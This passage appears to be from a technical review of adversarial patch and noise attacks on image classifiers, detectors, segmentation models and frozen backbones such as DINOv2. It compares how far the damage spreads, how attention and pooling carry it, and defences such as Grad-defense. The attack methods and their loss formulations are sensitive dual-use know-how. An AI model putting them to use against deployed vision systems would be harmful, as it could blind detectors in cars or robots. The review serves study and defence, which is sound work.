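where each $s$ is the score under that condition. It is 100% when the feature attack does as much damage as the attack designed for the task. Attacking the tile vectors reaches between 97 and 102% on both tasks. Applied to the 2022 patches, the same formula gives 99% for classification, 67% for detection and 106% for segmentation, the last against the weak version of the Pisa attack.

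When the attack targets the tile vectors, classification loses practically all of its score and segmentation loses 86 to 91%. The gap between the two tasks is 9 to 14 points, compared with 62 in the 2022 tests. It may be narrower because both tasks now share the same backbone, images and attack strength, or because the attack changed from a patch to noise, which reaches every part of the image. Testing a patch on the same frozen DINOv2 would distinguish between these explanations.

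An attacker who doesn't know the task still has to choose which features to disturb, and that choice can harm one task more than another. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025), which also uses noise, reports that attacks on a transformer's attention do more harm to segmentation, depth estimation and captioning, while attacks on its final embeddings do more harm to classification and retrieval. A fair test of which task is more fragile would therefore need to try attacks on several layers.

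### Task-blind patches since 2022

*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) attacks the kind of public encoder for which the threat is most realistic. Its loss makes a patched image's features closer to those of other images than to those of its clean version. A second term changes the image's fine texture. The patch covers 3% of the image, in the bottom-right corner. The attacker knows neither the encoder's training data nor the final task's data.

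They tested it on encoders from fourteen training methods, all with a ResNet-18 design, and on four classification datasets. The patches succeeded on just over 90% of images on average. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, a success rate of about 90% means the classifier does no better than if it gave the same answer for every image. The patches also made image retrieval worse. On traffic signs, mean average precision (here a score for ranked search results, not boxes) fell from 84–94 to 10–14. Zhou and colleagues name object detection as a use for such encoders but did not test it.

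In *Optimal Transport Based Adversarial Patch to Leverage Large Scale Attack Transferability*, the original team (Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues, 2024) tried to improve the weak transfer between models. They choose a wrong class, such as "bird house", collect the features of real images of that class, and train the patch to make the features of patched images follow the same distribution. Their earlier method pushed the features as far as possible in any direction. They measure the gap between the two distributions with the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least total movement that turns one cloud of points into the other.

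The results for each method are from the family of source models that transferred best. The new patch made unseen classifiers output the chosen class in up to 22.6% of cases on average, against 15.5% for Brown's method. An older feature attack that aims at a single target point reached 13.6%, so using features isn't enough by itself to make a patch transfer. The new method also requires some knowledge of the task, because the attacker needs labelled examples of the target class. All of these tests were on classification.

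More recent patches target models that combine vision with language. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) optimises one patch on the visual encoder of infrared models and reuses it, without further training, for classification, captioning and answering questions about images. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) attacks robot-control models with a loss that combines features, attention and the meaning of the instruction. At each step, the attack finds faint noise that weakens the patch, then improves the patch against the noisy images so that it depends less on the details of one model.

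Most of these attacks aim only to make the output wrong. According to *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026), no earlier attack of this kind steered the output towards a chosen target. The evidence for defences is similarly limited, with *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) evaluated mainly on classification.

Two papers from 2026 study detection and segmentation together. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* reports that perturbations made for one task also harm models for the other when their backbones are of the same type, even between ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-101. That fits the idea that the backbone matters more than the task, although the paper uses instance segmentation rather than semantic segmentation and its main attack is not a patch. Unlike Labarbarie's method, *Towards Universal Physical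 Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* uses the losses of both tasks, optimising a physical camouflage pattern against a detector and a segmentation model together.

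## How far from the patch the damage reaches

A patch can damage an output elsewhere in the image only if that output depends on the pixels the patch covers. Networks differ greatly in how much of the image each output depends on, which is one reason similar patches do such different amounts of damage.

### Receptive fields

The theoretical receptive field of an output is the part of the image that the network's layers connect to it. It follows from the architecture alone. If layer $l$ has filters $k_l$ positions wide and moves them in steps of $s_l$, the field after $L$ layers is

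$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i<l} s_i$$

pixels wide. A 3 × 3 filter in the first layer adds two pixels. Once the network has halved its grid five times, the same filter adds 64, because one step on the coarse grid covers 32 pixels of the image. For the layers that Redmon and Farhadi list for YOLOv2, the formula gives each cell of the final grid a field 566 pixels wide, larger than the 416-pixel image.

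A pixel can lie inside this field and still have almost no influence. Take five layers of filters three pixels wide, in one dimension, with equal weights throughout. The field is 11 pixels wide and 243 paths lead from it to the output. The middle pixel starts 51 of those paths, and the pixel at either end starts only one. The effective receptive field is the part of the image with an appreciable influence. It also depends on the learned weights, so researchers have to measure it. Yuan and colleagues do this for segmentation models by computing

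$$\sum_{c} \frac{\partial Y_{H/2,\,W/2,\,c}}{\partial X},$$

the derivative of the scores $Y$ at the central pixel with respect to the image $X$, summed over the classes $c$ and averaged over 1,000 images. (They describe $Y$ as probabilities, but those always add up to 1, so the sum would have a derivative of zero. They presumably used the raw scores.)

### Taking the context away from YOLOv2

Saha and colleagues tested the role of context by replacing all of YOLOv2's filters after layer 16 with 1 × 1 filters, which combine the channels at one position without using neighbouring positions. By the formula above, this shrinks the theoretical receptive field from 566 pixels to 182. The universal corner patch then no longer lowered the mAP, which was 59.55 on clean images and 59.57 on patched ones. No class lost more than 1.3 points.

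In theory the patch could still have affected some detections, because it lies inside the smaller receptive field of 36 of the 169 grid cells, compared with 144 before. But for many of those cells it is near the edge of the field, where its influence is small, and few of the scored objects are likely to be centred in any of the 36.

Clean mAP fell by 17 points. Sofas lost 34 points and trains 33, while cars and bottles lost only about 6 each, as expected if a 182-pixel field is too small for an object that fills the frame. The smaller filters also have only a ninth as many weights, which probably accounts for some of the loss.

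The team's preferred defence, Grad-defense, keeps the filters and discourages the detector from using distant features. During training, they take the confidence $y^c$ of each detection and compute how strongly it depends on each position $(i,j)$ of layer 16, adding up over the channels $k$:

$$\beta_{ij} = \sum_k \left| \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \right|, \qquad \hat{\beta}_{ij} = \frac{\beta_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} \beta_{ij}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(i,j) \in B} \hat{\beta}_{ij}.$$

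Here $A^k_{ij}$ is an activation and $B$ is the detected box. If 70% of the detector's confidence in a dog depends on positions inside the dog's box, the loss is −0.7, and training can lower it to −1 by moving the remaining dependence inside. The total loss adds this term to YOLOv2's usual loss with equal weight. Because the term uses the detected box, it also works on photographs without labels, and the allowed region grows with the object.

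| Version of YOLOv2 | Clean mAP | With universal patch | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.6 |
| 1 × 1 filters after layer 16 | 59.55 | 59.57 | 0.0 |
| Trained on images with pasted-in objects | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.3 |
| Grad-defense (penalty at layer 16) | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.3 |
| Same penalty applied to the pixels | 65.80 | 48.97 | 16.8 |
| Trained on patched images | 70.47 | 50.47 | 20.0 |

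Grad-defense lowers clean mAP by less than a point and cuts the damage almost in half. The third row shows a different way of weakening context, in which Saha's team cut an object out of one VOC photograph and pasted it into another, so that surroundings became a poor guide to what an object was. This reduced the patch's effect further but lowered clean mAP by 11 points. Training on patched images also lowered clean mAP but gave no protection, so a drop in clean accuracy doesn't by itself make a detector more robust.

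Grad-defense probably doesn't stop the patch completely for two reasons. The penalty applies at layer 16, where each position already has a theoretical receptive field of 166 pixels, so a position just inside the box can still depend on pixels well outside it. The penalty also controls derivatives on ordinary training images, but derivatives describe the effect of small pixel changes, and a patch makes large ones. The 1 × 1 filters remove the connection to distant pixels, so no choice of patch pixels can restore it.

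### The footprint of a patch in the features

Labarbarie and colleagues measured how far an attack moved the features at each position in the last stage of a classifier, ResNet-50, and averaged the distances over 1,000 images. The changes caused by their corner patch were concentrated around the patch, while those caused by noise spread over the whole feature map.

The noise result is unsurprising, because noise alters every pixel. The patch result is more informative, because it shows that the patch's influence fades well inside the theoretical receptive field of ResNet-50's last stage. That field is over 400 pixels wide, and the images were only about 250 pixels wide, so every position could in principle respond to the patch.

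The map may still understate how far a patch can reach. Within each channel, the gradient of the team's loss is largest at the positions where the features have already changed most, so the optimisation strengthens the disturbance where it starts, next to the patch. On ResNet-18, which the patch was not made for, even the effect next to the patch almost vanished.

### Attacking from a distance

Published findings on segmentation models seem to conflict. Rossolini and colleagues conclude that a patch often affects only the area around it, but Nakka and Salzmann had earlier changed the labels of cars and people by attacking distant parts of the image. Rossolini's team attributes the difference to the networks in the earlier study, which included none of the fast models a car would need and contained modules that might be easy to attack.

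Nakka and Salzmann compared five networks. FCN makes little use of wide context. DRN widens its receptive field with dilated convolutions, whose filters skip over positions. PSPNet pools features over large regions, while PSANet and DANet let each position collect information from all others. FCN, PSPNet and PSANet all use the ResNet-50 backbone, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the context module.

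The distance test used 150 Cityscapes images, reduced to 512 × 1024 pixels, in which vehicles fill at least 8% of the picture. The attacker could alter only pixels of static classes, such as road and building, that were at least $d$ pixels from any vehicle or person. The attacker targeted each image separately, aiming to make the model give vehicles and people the label of the nearest background. The table shows the percentage of vehicle and person pixels that took that label.

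| Network | $d = 0$ | $d = 50$ | $d = 100$ | $d = 150$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 64 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DRN | 86 | 22 | 3 | 1 |
| DANet | 90 | 81 | 43 | 10 |
| PSPNet | 90 | 73 | 60 | 23 |
| PSANet | 90 | 71 | 65 | 47 |

At a distance of 100 pixels, equivalent to 200 pixels in a full-size Cityscapes image, the attack has no effect on FCN but still changes most of the target pixels on PSPNet and PSANet. A larger distance also leaves fewer pixels to alter, but all five networks faced the same restriction, so it can't explain the differences between them.

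These attacks were much larger than a patch, because the attacker could use almost all of the distant background. In the tests at a distance, the changes reached between a quarter and a half of the full brightness range. In another test, Nakka and Salzmann confined the attack to a few rectangles by dividing the background into blocks of 60 × 120 pixels and adding a penalty that pushes the changes in whole blocks to zero, which identifies the blocks that matter most. With 95% of the background unchanged, the attack changed 44% of the target pixels on PSANet, 21% on both PSPNet and DANet, and 1% on FCN.

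The same experiment on 250 Pascal VOC images attacked all twenty object classes from the background. For FCN and PSANet, the table in the main paper gives the exact figures reported for Cityscapes, which must be a mistake. The supplement gives 13% for FCN and 68% for PSANet, again with 95% of the background untouched, so the gap between the two networks also appears outside street scenes.

The central rectangle of noise described earlier is the most similar to the universal patches used in Pisa. The researchers optimised it on 100 Cityscapes images and tested it on 400 others. The table gives the percentage of all pixels that changed class, including those under the rectangle.

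| Network | 1.0% of the image | 2.3% | 4.0% | 9.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 2 | 4 | 9 | 18 |
| DRN | 3 | 8 | 14 | 28 |
| DANet | 4 | 10 | 15 | 42 |
| PSPNet | 3 | 11 | 27 | 83 |
| PSANet | 37 | 60 | 70 | 90 |

On FCN, the changed area is about twice the size of the rectangle, and in the paper's example images it stays close to the rectangle. On PSANet, a rectangle covering 1% of the image changes more than a third of the labels.

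Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to such attacks because their accuracy comes from context. The link to context is better supported than the link to accuracy. DRN has a slightly lower clean mIoU than FCN (0.64 against 0.66) but is easier to attack in nearly every test. Nakka and Salzmann also trained a U-Net, an older design, which reached an mIoU of only 0.34. When the attacker could alter all of the background in small steps, 76% of the target pixels on U-Net took the attacker's label, compared with 29% on FCN.

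### Painting a chosen spot

*IPatch* (Mirsky, 2021) set a more precise goal, to make a segmentation model predict a particular class at a particular place away from the patch. The loss compares the output with the desired labels only inside a small region. The images came from CamVid, a street-scene dataset smaller than Cityscapes, and were about 360 × 480 pixels.

The per-image tests used a patch 80 pixels wide to change the predicted class of a square 20 pixels wide near the centre of the image. An attack counted as a success if the model assigned the chosen class to at least 80% of the square. The patch worked well for all classes until it was about 62% of the way from the centre to the bottom-right corner. Beyond that, the success rates for tree and sky dropped sharply. The patch had to be at least roughly 60 to 75 pixels wide to fool the model, and at 100 pixels nearly every attack succeeded.

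Mirsky also made one universal patch per class, which had to work at varying sizes and anywhere in the bottom-right quarter of the image. On unseen images, the universal "tree" patch succeeded 98% of the time (misprinted in the text as 0.98%), compared with about 50% for per-image patches, even though the model never finds a tree at that spot in the clean images. The universal patch probably did better because each per-image patch had only three minutes of training. For "building", however, the universal patch succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 65% for per-image patches.

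The content of the scene also matters. The patch could not create distant objects in a blank image, and extending an existing region was easier than starting a new one. Mirsky suggests that the patch imitates context, much as water in a picture makes a boat more likely. Attacks on the detector YOLOv3 did work on blank images, and the paper does not settle why. A patch made YOLOv3 report a person in the middle of the road in 85% of cases. The attack was much harder on YOLOv3's finer grids, which detect smaller objects and, Mirsky thinks, depend less on context.

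Like DPatch, the patches also became stronger without clipping. Mirsky's explanation is that extreme values can exploit weak connections between distant parts of the image.

One of Mirsky's results contradicts the earlier study. In a comparison of 32 models, which combined eight encoders with four architectures, PSPNet was the least susceptible architecture. FPN and Unet++, which pass features from early layers directly to later ones, were among the most susceptible. Pooling spreads a disturbance over whole regions, which may help an attacker disrupt a whole scene but not change one small square to a chosen class, although Nakka and Salzmann's attack also had a specific target and succeeded on PSPNet. The conflict remains unresolved because their attacker could alter far more of the image, and Mirsky used only ten images and three minutes of training per image.

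### Tailored patches or context-heavy networks?

The type of attack doesn't seem to fully explain why the Pisa study disagrees with the other two. Unlike a universal patch, a patch made for one image can exploit the exact layout of that scene. But the universal rectangle on PSANet and Mirsky's universal "tree" patch both affect distant pixels, and Nesti's team in Pisa found that a universal patch reduced PSPNet's mIoU to almost nothing. FCN kept its labels 100 pixels away even when the attacker tailored the changes to each image.

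The choice of network better explains how far the damage reaches. Damage stays local on FCN and often on the real-time models, but spreads on PSPNet and PSANet, whether or not the attack is universal. The two groups aren't fully distinct, because BiSeNet is a real-time model that also has attention modules, and the largest single patch damaged it more than it damaged ICNet or DDRNet.

Tailoring the patch does seem to matter for real-time models. Rossolini's team used per-image patches to make DDRNet label road as sidewalk. These patches were halfway up the picture, with their lower edges about 400 pixels above the bottom, so some of the mislabelled road must have been hundreds of pixels away. Their universal patches with the same aim removed most of the road from DDRNet's output, which also requires damage far from the patch. Their conclusion that damage is confined to the neighbourhood of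 the patch therefore fits their untargeted attacks better than this targeted one.

Nakka and Salzmann used half-size images and Rossolini's team used full-size ones, which could exaggerate the contrast between their studies. A convolutional network's receptive field has a fixed width in pixels, so it covers twice as much of the scene when the image is half as large. Image size matters less for networks that pool over the whole image, and it can't explain why FCN and PSANet differ on the same images.

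### How pooling and attention carry a disturbance

Pyramid pooling, the context module in PSPNet, averages the features over regions of several sizes, up to the whole image, and appends the averages to the features at every position. Suppose a channel normally has the value 1, and a patch covering 2% of the positions raises it to 51 there. The average over the whole image rises from 1 to 2, and every position receives the doubled average. Averaging makes the increase fifty times smaller, but a large enough increase at the patch still changes the features across the whole image.

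Attention doesn't have to dilute it at all. The new feature at position $i$ is a weighted sum over all positions $j$:

$$y_i = \sum_j M_{ij} v_j, \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{\exp(A_{ij})}{\sum_{j'} \exp(A_{ij'})},$$

where $v_j$ is the information at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ scores how relevant it is to position $i$. With 1,000 positions and equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.001. If a patch raises the score of one position from 0 to 7, that position's weight rises to 0.52. The patch can thus increase its own influence as well as change the information it passes on, and it can do so at any distance.

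Yuan and colleagues compared models with and without attention on ADE20K. They used a 150 × 150 pixel patch in a lower corner to try to make each model output a false label map for the whole image, either with every class replaced or made of stripes. The table shows the mIoU between the model's output and the attacker's map, so a higher score means a more successful attack.

| Segmentation head and backbone | Attention | Replaced classes | Stripes |
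|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt | None | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| FCN, ResNet-101 | None | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| FPN, PoolFormer | None | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| UPerNet, Swin | Local | 20.8 | 16.5 |
| SeMask, Swin | Local | 29.3 | 26.1 |
| Nonlocal, ResNet-50 | Global | 40.4 | 38.7 |
| Segmenter, ViT | Global | 74.6 | 64.2 |
| UPerNet, DeiT | Global | 79.2 | 85.1 |

The team also plotted the effective receptive field for one model of each kind. It is fairly small for the ConvNeXt model, moderate for SeMask with Swin, whose attention works within windows, and covers almost the whole image for Segmenter with ViT.

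Two rows help separate the effect of attention from the other differences between these models. PoolFormer is laid out like a transformer but uses pooling instead of attention, and it resists the attack about as well as the convolutional models. Nonlocal adds global attention to a convolutional backbone, and the attacker's success rises to 40%. PSPNet pools over far larger regions than PoolFormer, so PoolFormer's result doesn't show that all pooling is harmless.

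A corner patch can only produce a false map of the whole image if its influence reaches the opposite corner, so this test favours models with small receptive fields. The attention models rank in a similar order by accuracy against the true labels. Under attack, Nonlocal labels 9% of the pixels outside the patch correctly and SegFormer, another transformer with global attention, 8%, compared with 35% for SeMask and 42% for UPerNet with Swin. The position of the patch hardly matters on SegFormer, where the match with the attacker's map is 47 to 49% with the patch in any of the four corners and 52% with it in the centre.

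### Limiting the attention that one position can get

Yuan and colleagues propose a remedy that they call the Robust Attention Mechanism. Its main part squeezes each attention score into a fixed range before computing the weights:

$$A' = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{A}{1 + |A|} + 1\right) \log\left((N - 1)\,\frac{T}{1 - T}\right).$$

$N$ is the number of positions and $T$ is a limit between 0 and 1. The fraction $A/(1+|A|)$ lies between −1 and 1, so $A'$ lies between 0 and the logarithm. A position's weight is largest when it has the highest possible score and all the others have the lowest, and it then equals $T$, which the team set to 0.3. The second part deletes half of the weights at random, including when the model is in use. On SegFormer, the first part lowered the match with the attacker's map from 49% to 34%, and adding the second lowered it only to 33.7%.

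| Model | Clean mIoU: before / after | Match with attacker's map | Correct pixels under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlocal, ResNet-50 | 42.1 / 42.0 | 40.4 / 14.6 | 9.1 / 25.6 |
| SegFormer | – | 49.3 / 33.7 | 7.6 / 13.9 |
| Segmenter, ViT | 49.7 / 49.1 | 70.4 / 53.8 | – |
| UPerNet, DeiT | 45.4 / 44.1 | 79.2 / 51.7 | – |
| SeMask, Swin | 49.4 / 48.6 | 30.6 / 18.3 | 34.5 / 45.1 |
| UPerNet, Swin | 47.6 / 46.8 | 22.8 / 14.3 | 41.6 / 49.5 |

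(These figures are for the map with replaced classes. Some of the "before" values differ slightly from those in the previous table because the paper prints two versions.)

The remedy lowers clean mIoU by about a point at most and makes the output much harder for the attacker to control. It does less to keep the output correct, as SegFormer still mislabels 86% of the pixels outside the patch.

A likely reason is that the limit applies to each position separately, while a patch covers many. If a transformer divides the image into tiles of 16 × 16 pixels, a 150 × 150 patch covers about 88 of them. If there are 1,000 positions, and those 88 have the highest possible score while the rest have a raw score of zero, the patch gets two thirds of the weight even though no single position gets more than 1%.

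In the newer *Cross-Model Transferability*, the convolutional BiSeNetV2's score on Cityscapes fell slightly more than that of SegFormer, a transformer, so the results don't show that attention is the weak point. The scores cover the whole image, so they don't measure how far from the patch the errors were in either network.

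## What the task head and fine-tuning change on a shared backbone

A backbone that serves several tasks looks like a single point of failure. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, write that a perturbation which fools such a backbone compromises every task built on it at once. Spelled out for a patch, the argument has four premises:

1. The patch changes the features that the backbone computes.
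2. Every task head takes the changed features as input.
3. The outputs that the benchmark scores depend on those features enough to change with them.
4. The metric counts the change as a loss.

If all four hold, every task loses points, though the loss could be two points or seventy. The argument is weakest in its use of "features", because a backbone computes hundreds or thousands of numbers at each position, and a patch can change one set of them while a head relies mostly on another.

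### Routes around the damaged features

YOLOv2's detection layers take both the 13 × 13 map from the end of Darknet-19 and a finer 26 × 26 map from an earlier layer, which Redmon and Farhadi route around the later layers with a "passthrough" connection. Each position on the 26 × 26 map depends on at most 166 × 166 pixels of the image, so a 100 × 100 patch in the corner can change only about 120 of the map's 676 positions, whatever the patch looks like.

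Labarbarie's team attacked only the last layer of Darknet-19, so the detector's second input stayed largely clean. This may be one reason their patch lowered the detector's mAP by only 13.7 points, but they didn't test this explanation.

BiSeNet has a similar bypass. Its Spatial Path has only three main convolutional layers, which preserve fine detail, so a patch can hardly affect this branch's output beyond the patch's own edges. The carpet-bombing patch targeted the last two layers of the other branch, the Context Path. BiSeNet's mIoU still fell from 69.00 to 43.11, even though the Spatial Path's features were nearly clean. Presumably the Spatial Path supplies outlines and textures but little information about what the objects are. One could measure how much it protects the model by giving the head one branch's features from the patched image and the other's from the clean image.

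A head on a transformer such as DINOv2 can use the tile vectors, the summary vector or both. Giving heads separate inputs provided little protection against the noise attacks of Pulfer and colleagues. Their attack on the summary vector alone lowered the segmentation score from 81.4 to 19.2, because the attacker changes pixels and attention mixes information from every tile into every vector. In some of their tests, the segmentation head also appends the summary vector to each tile's vector, so damage to the summary vector affects the label of every pixel.

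### Changes that a head ignores

A linear head gives class $c$ the score $w_c \cdot f + b_c$, where $f$ is the feature vector, $w_c$ a list of weights and $b_c$ a constant. If an attack moves the features by $\Delta$, the lead of class $a$ over class $b$ changes by

$$(w_a - w_b) \cdot \Delta.$$

This is zero whenever $\Delta$ is perpendicular to $w_a - w_b$. ResNet-50's ImageNet classifier has 1,000 weight vectors, and the differences between them span at most 999 of the 2,048 feature dimensions. The features can therefore move any distance in at least 1,049 independent directions without changing the label, and much of the change produced by an attack that only maximises feature distance may be in those directions.

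Two heads on the same backbone may also respond to different directions in the backbone's feature space. The smallest DINOv2 model outputs 384 numbers per tile. A linear head that sorts tiles into VOC's 20 classes and background responds to at most 20 directions, and a head for another task could respond to 20 others. An attack made through one head's loss might then not affect the other head.

On DINOv2, attacks transferred better from classification to segmentation than the reverse. Noise made through the classification loss did 85% as much damage to segmentation as noise made for segmentation, but noise made for segmentation did only 58% as much damage to classification as noise made for classification. On the next larger DINOv2, the figures were 93% and 55%. Pulfer and colleagues conclude that attacks made for one task have a limited effect on others, which is true of the segmentation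 attack but hardly of the classification attack.

One possible reason is that a segmentation attack can succeed by giving each tile a different wrong label. A classifier combines evidence from the whole image, so such errors may partly cancel and leave the right class with the highest score. To change that result, an attack probably has to damage many tiles in the same way.

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, tried to measure how much a head amplifies a disturbance. They took eight ResNet-50 backbones, seven of them trained without labels, froze them, and trained a linear classifier on each. With $\ell$ for the class scores, they computed

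$$D = \frac{\operatorname{mean}\left(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell_{\text{adv}})\right)}{\operatorname{mean}\left(1 - \cos(f, f_{\text{adv}})\right)}.$$

A high $D$ means that noise turns the class scores much further than the features. On CIFAR-10, a backbone trained with SwAV had a $D$ of 3.1 and lost 79% of its accuracy to a single-step noise attack, while one trained with SimCLR had a $D$ of 1.5 and lost 58%. Differences in $D$ accounted for 56 to 85% of the variation in accuracy loss between backbones, depending on the test. The supervised backbone doesn't fit this pattern well, since it lost the least accuracy (53%) even though its $D$ of 1.8 was higher than SimCLR's.

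(The caption to their results labels a high ratio "backbone dominant", while their text blames the head. The formula supports the text, because the head produces the numerator.)

They also compare the lengths of the two changes as a ratio. This ratio is harder to interpret, because doubling every feature and halving the head's weights would halve it without changing any prediction.

### One decision or many

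Suppose a dog fills a photograph and the backbone turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of features. A linear head gives "dog" a score of 5 and "toaster" a score of 0 at all 49 positions. Then a patch in the corner changes the scores at nine positions to 0 for "dog" and 30 for "toaster".

A classifier averages the features over the grid before scoring them, which for a linear head is the same as averaging the scores. The average score is $40 \times 5 / 49 \approx 4.1$ for "dog" and $9 \times 30 / 49 \approx 5.5$ for "toaster", so the classifier wrongly predicts "toaster". A segmentation model with the same features and weights applies the head at each position instead. It labels 40 positions "dog" and nine "toaster", and so correctly labels about 82% of the image.

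A detector that predicts boxes from each position would report a toaster in the corner and could still report the dog from a position near the middle. Brown's team predicted this outcome in 2017.

Averaging can also protect the classifier. If the patch raised "toaster" only to 20, its average would be 3.7 and the classifier would still answer "dog", but the segmentation model would still mislabel the same nine positions. The segmentation model therefore makes the same local errors whether the disturbance is weak or strong, while only a strong one changes the classifier's answer. This probably explains how Labarbarie's corner patch could reduce ResNet-50's accuracy to below 1% although it mainly changed the features near the corner.

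The example assumes the disturbance stays near the patch. If pooling or attention spreads it across the image, a segmentation model can fail everywhere too, as PSPNet did in the Pisa group's tests.

### One frozen backbone under whole-image noise

Most studies that attach several heads to one frozen backbone use faint noise over the whole image rather than patches. The noise reaches every position directly, so local predictions lose the advantage they have against a patch. These studies can show whether heads differ when the whole image is perturbed, but not how far the damage from a patch would spread.

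Belousov and colleagues test a defence that reduces the number of colour levels in the image. Their scores without any defence, for the smallest DINOv2 on Pascal VOC, compare two tasks under the same noise limit of 3/255 of the brightness range per pixel:

| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89 | 79.26 |
| PGD | 0.00 | 10.50 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.00 | 13.48 |
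| SIA | 0.39 | 21.26 |

MI-FGSM adds momentum to the gradient steps, and SIA averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image, so that the noise survives processing. All three attacks reduce the classifier's score to zero, while segmentation keeps between 13 and 27% of its clean score. The noise for each task came from that task's own loss, so the two heads received different damaged features. Still, the attacker has to change thousands of separate pixel labels in segmentation with the same noise budget, so it isn't surprising that some stay correct.

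The image retrieval score on the same backbone fell from 84.46 to 0.46 under PGD. Retrieval has no trained head and ranks images by how similar their features are, so damage to the features directly affects the ranking.

A head can also limit the harm when the attacker doesn't know which head is used. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports results for two linear heads on DINOv2, one for segmentation on ADE20K and one for estimating each pixel's distance on NYU-Depth, a set of indoor scenes. One version of the attack multiplies the clean and attacked attention weights for each pair of tiles and lowers the sum of these products, which pushes each tile toward drawing its information from tiles it previously ignored. Another version moves the final embeddings away from their clean values.

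| Attack on the small DINOv2 | Segmentation mIoU | Depth error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.420 | 0.49 |
| Through the task's own head | 0.010 | 2.60 |
| On attention | 0.008 | 1.50 |
| On embeddings | 0.026 | 1.44 |

The attention attack ruins segmentation as thoroughly as the attack that uses the head, but it adds only about half as much error to depth estimates. Any wrong label is a segmentation error, so disrupting the features is enough. For depth, an attacker who knows the head can push the estimates consistently towards larger errors, while disrupting only the features makes some pixels look too near and others too far, with less total error.

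The embedding attack was weaker than the attention attack on segmentation but stronger on classification. Against the ViT-B/16 classifier, it succeeded on 97.9% of images, compared with 86.4% for the attention attack. But the classification tests used different backbones and a quarter of the noise limit (2/255 instead of 8/255), so the task alone may not explain the reversal.

An attack can damage two tasks about equally but seem to hurt one less because guessing scores higher on it. Pulfer's team attacked the visual encoder of PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures, without using its language component. Accuracy fell from 95.9 to 76.0 on yes/no questions and from 76.9 to 41.6 on open-ended questions. Guessing would get about half of the yes/no questions right, which makes the model look more robust on them. Measured above that baseline of 50, the model kept 57% of its yes/no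 score, close to the 54% it kept on open-ended questions.

### Does the head outweigh the backbone?

Çağatan's team argue that it does for segmentation. For each of their eight frozen backbones, they trained a DeepLabV3+ segmentation model on VOC and a Faster R-CNN person detector on INRIA. Each cell shows the clean score and the average score under several attacks.

| Backbone | ImageNet accuracy | VOC mIoU | INRIA mAP |
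|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 → 36.5 | 76.9 → 20.5 | 88.4 → 21.9 |
| BYOL | 74.6 → 38.9 | 76.7 → 19.0 | 87.4 → 17.3 |
| DINO | 75.3 → 34.2 | 77.0 → 18.9 | 87.6 → 22.0 |
| MoCoV3 | 74.6 → 40.5 | 76.2 → 19.9 | 87.3 → 18.5 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 → 32.1 | 75.6 → 19.3 | 87.7 → 13.1 |
| Supervised | 76.1 → 34.5 | 74.2 → 16.5 | 86.1 → 18.0 |
| SwAV | 75.3 → 32.6 | 76.5 → 19.2 | 86.6 → 20.5 |
| VICReg | 71.3 → 37.0 | 77.9 → 20.5 | 88.4 → 14.0 |

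The segmentation attacks use noise, while the detection attacks use T-SEA, which makes patches that are placed on people. Because the attacks differ, the last two columns don't show which task is more fragile.

On VOC, every model lost between 73 and 78% of its mIoU. Çağatan and colleagues suggest, based on these similar losses, that the attacks mainly target the segmentation modules and not the backbones. The similarity doesn't show this, because eight backbones that all failed would produce the same pattern. The feature attack on DINOv2 is evidence against their suggestion, at least for that backbone, because it did 97% as much damage as the attack that used the segmentation head, without using the head itself.

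They also report no strong link between a backbone's robustness on ImageNet and its robustness in segmentation. The two relative losses in the table have a moderate correlation of about 0.6, but with eight backbones this could easily be chance.

The choice of backbone made more difference for detection, with losses between 75 and 85%. MoCoV3, the most robust backbone on ImageNet, was only average in detection. A backbone's robustness in classification is therefore a weak guide to the robustness of a detector built on it.

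### When fine-tuning changes the backbone

An attacker can design a patch to disturb the features of a public backbone. Those features stay the same if developers freeze the backbone, but developers often fine-tune it on their own task, which changes the features.

To track this process, Labarbarie and colleagues made a patch to disturb the last layer of Darknet-19 as trained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned that network on VOC as the backbone of YOLOv2. They saved a copy of the network every 300 iterations and measured, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, how much the original patch still changed each channel of that layer.

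The patch's effect shrank sharply early in training. After 600 iterations, the pattern of the effect across channels had also changed, and channels that the patch had barely moved in the original network could now be among those it moved most. The team suggest that either the weights changed so quickly that the original network was no longer relevant, or fine-tuning changed which features matter. The new detection layers may have contributed, because untrained layers make large errors at first, which cause large updates to the backbone.

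The researchers mention, without giving figures, that they could make a new patch for every saved copy. Fine-tuning thus disabled one particular patch but didn't make the network robust. They measured only how the features moved, not mAP, so the experiment doesn't show how many objects the finished detector would miss with the old patch in view.

How well an attack works after fine-tuning seems to depend heavily on how much of the backbone changes. Pulfer's team made adversarial noise using three public backbones and tested it on versions they had fine-tuned for ImageNet classification. LoRA fine-tuning keeps the original weights and adds small trainable matrices, here in the attention layers, while full fine-tuning updates all the weights. The table shows accuracy under attack on Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes.

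| Attack | Backbone | No fine-tuning | LoRA | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On features | DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| | MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
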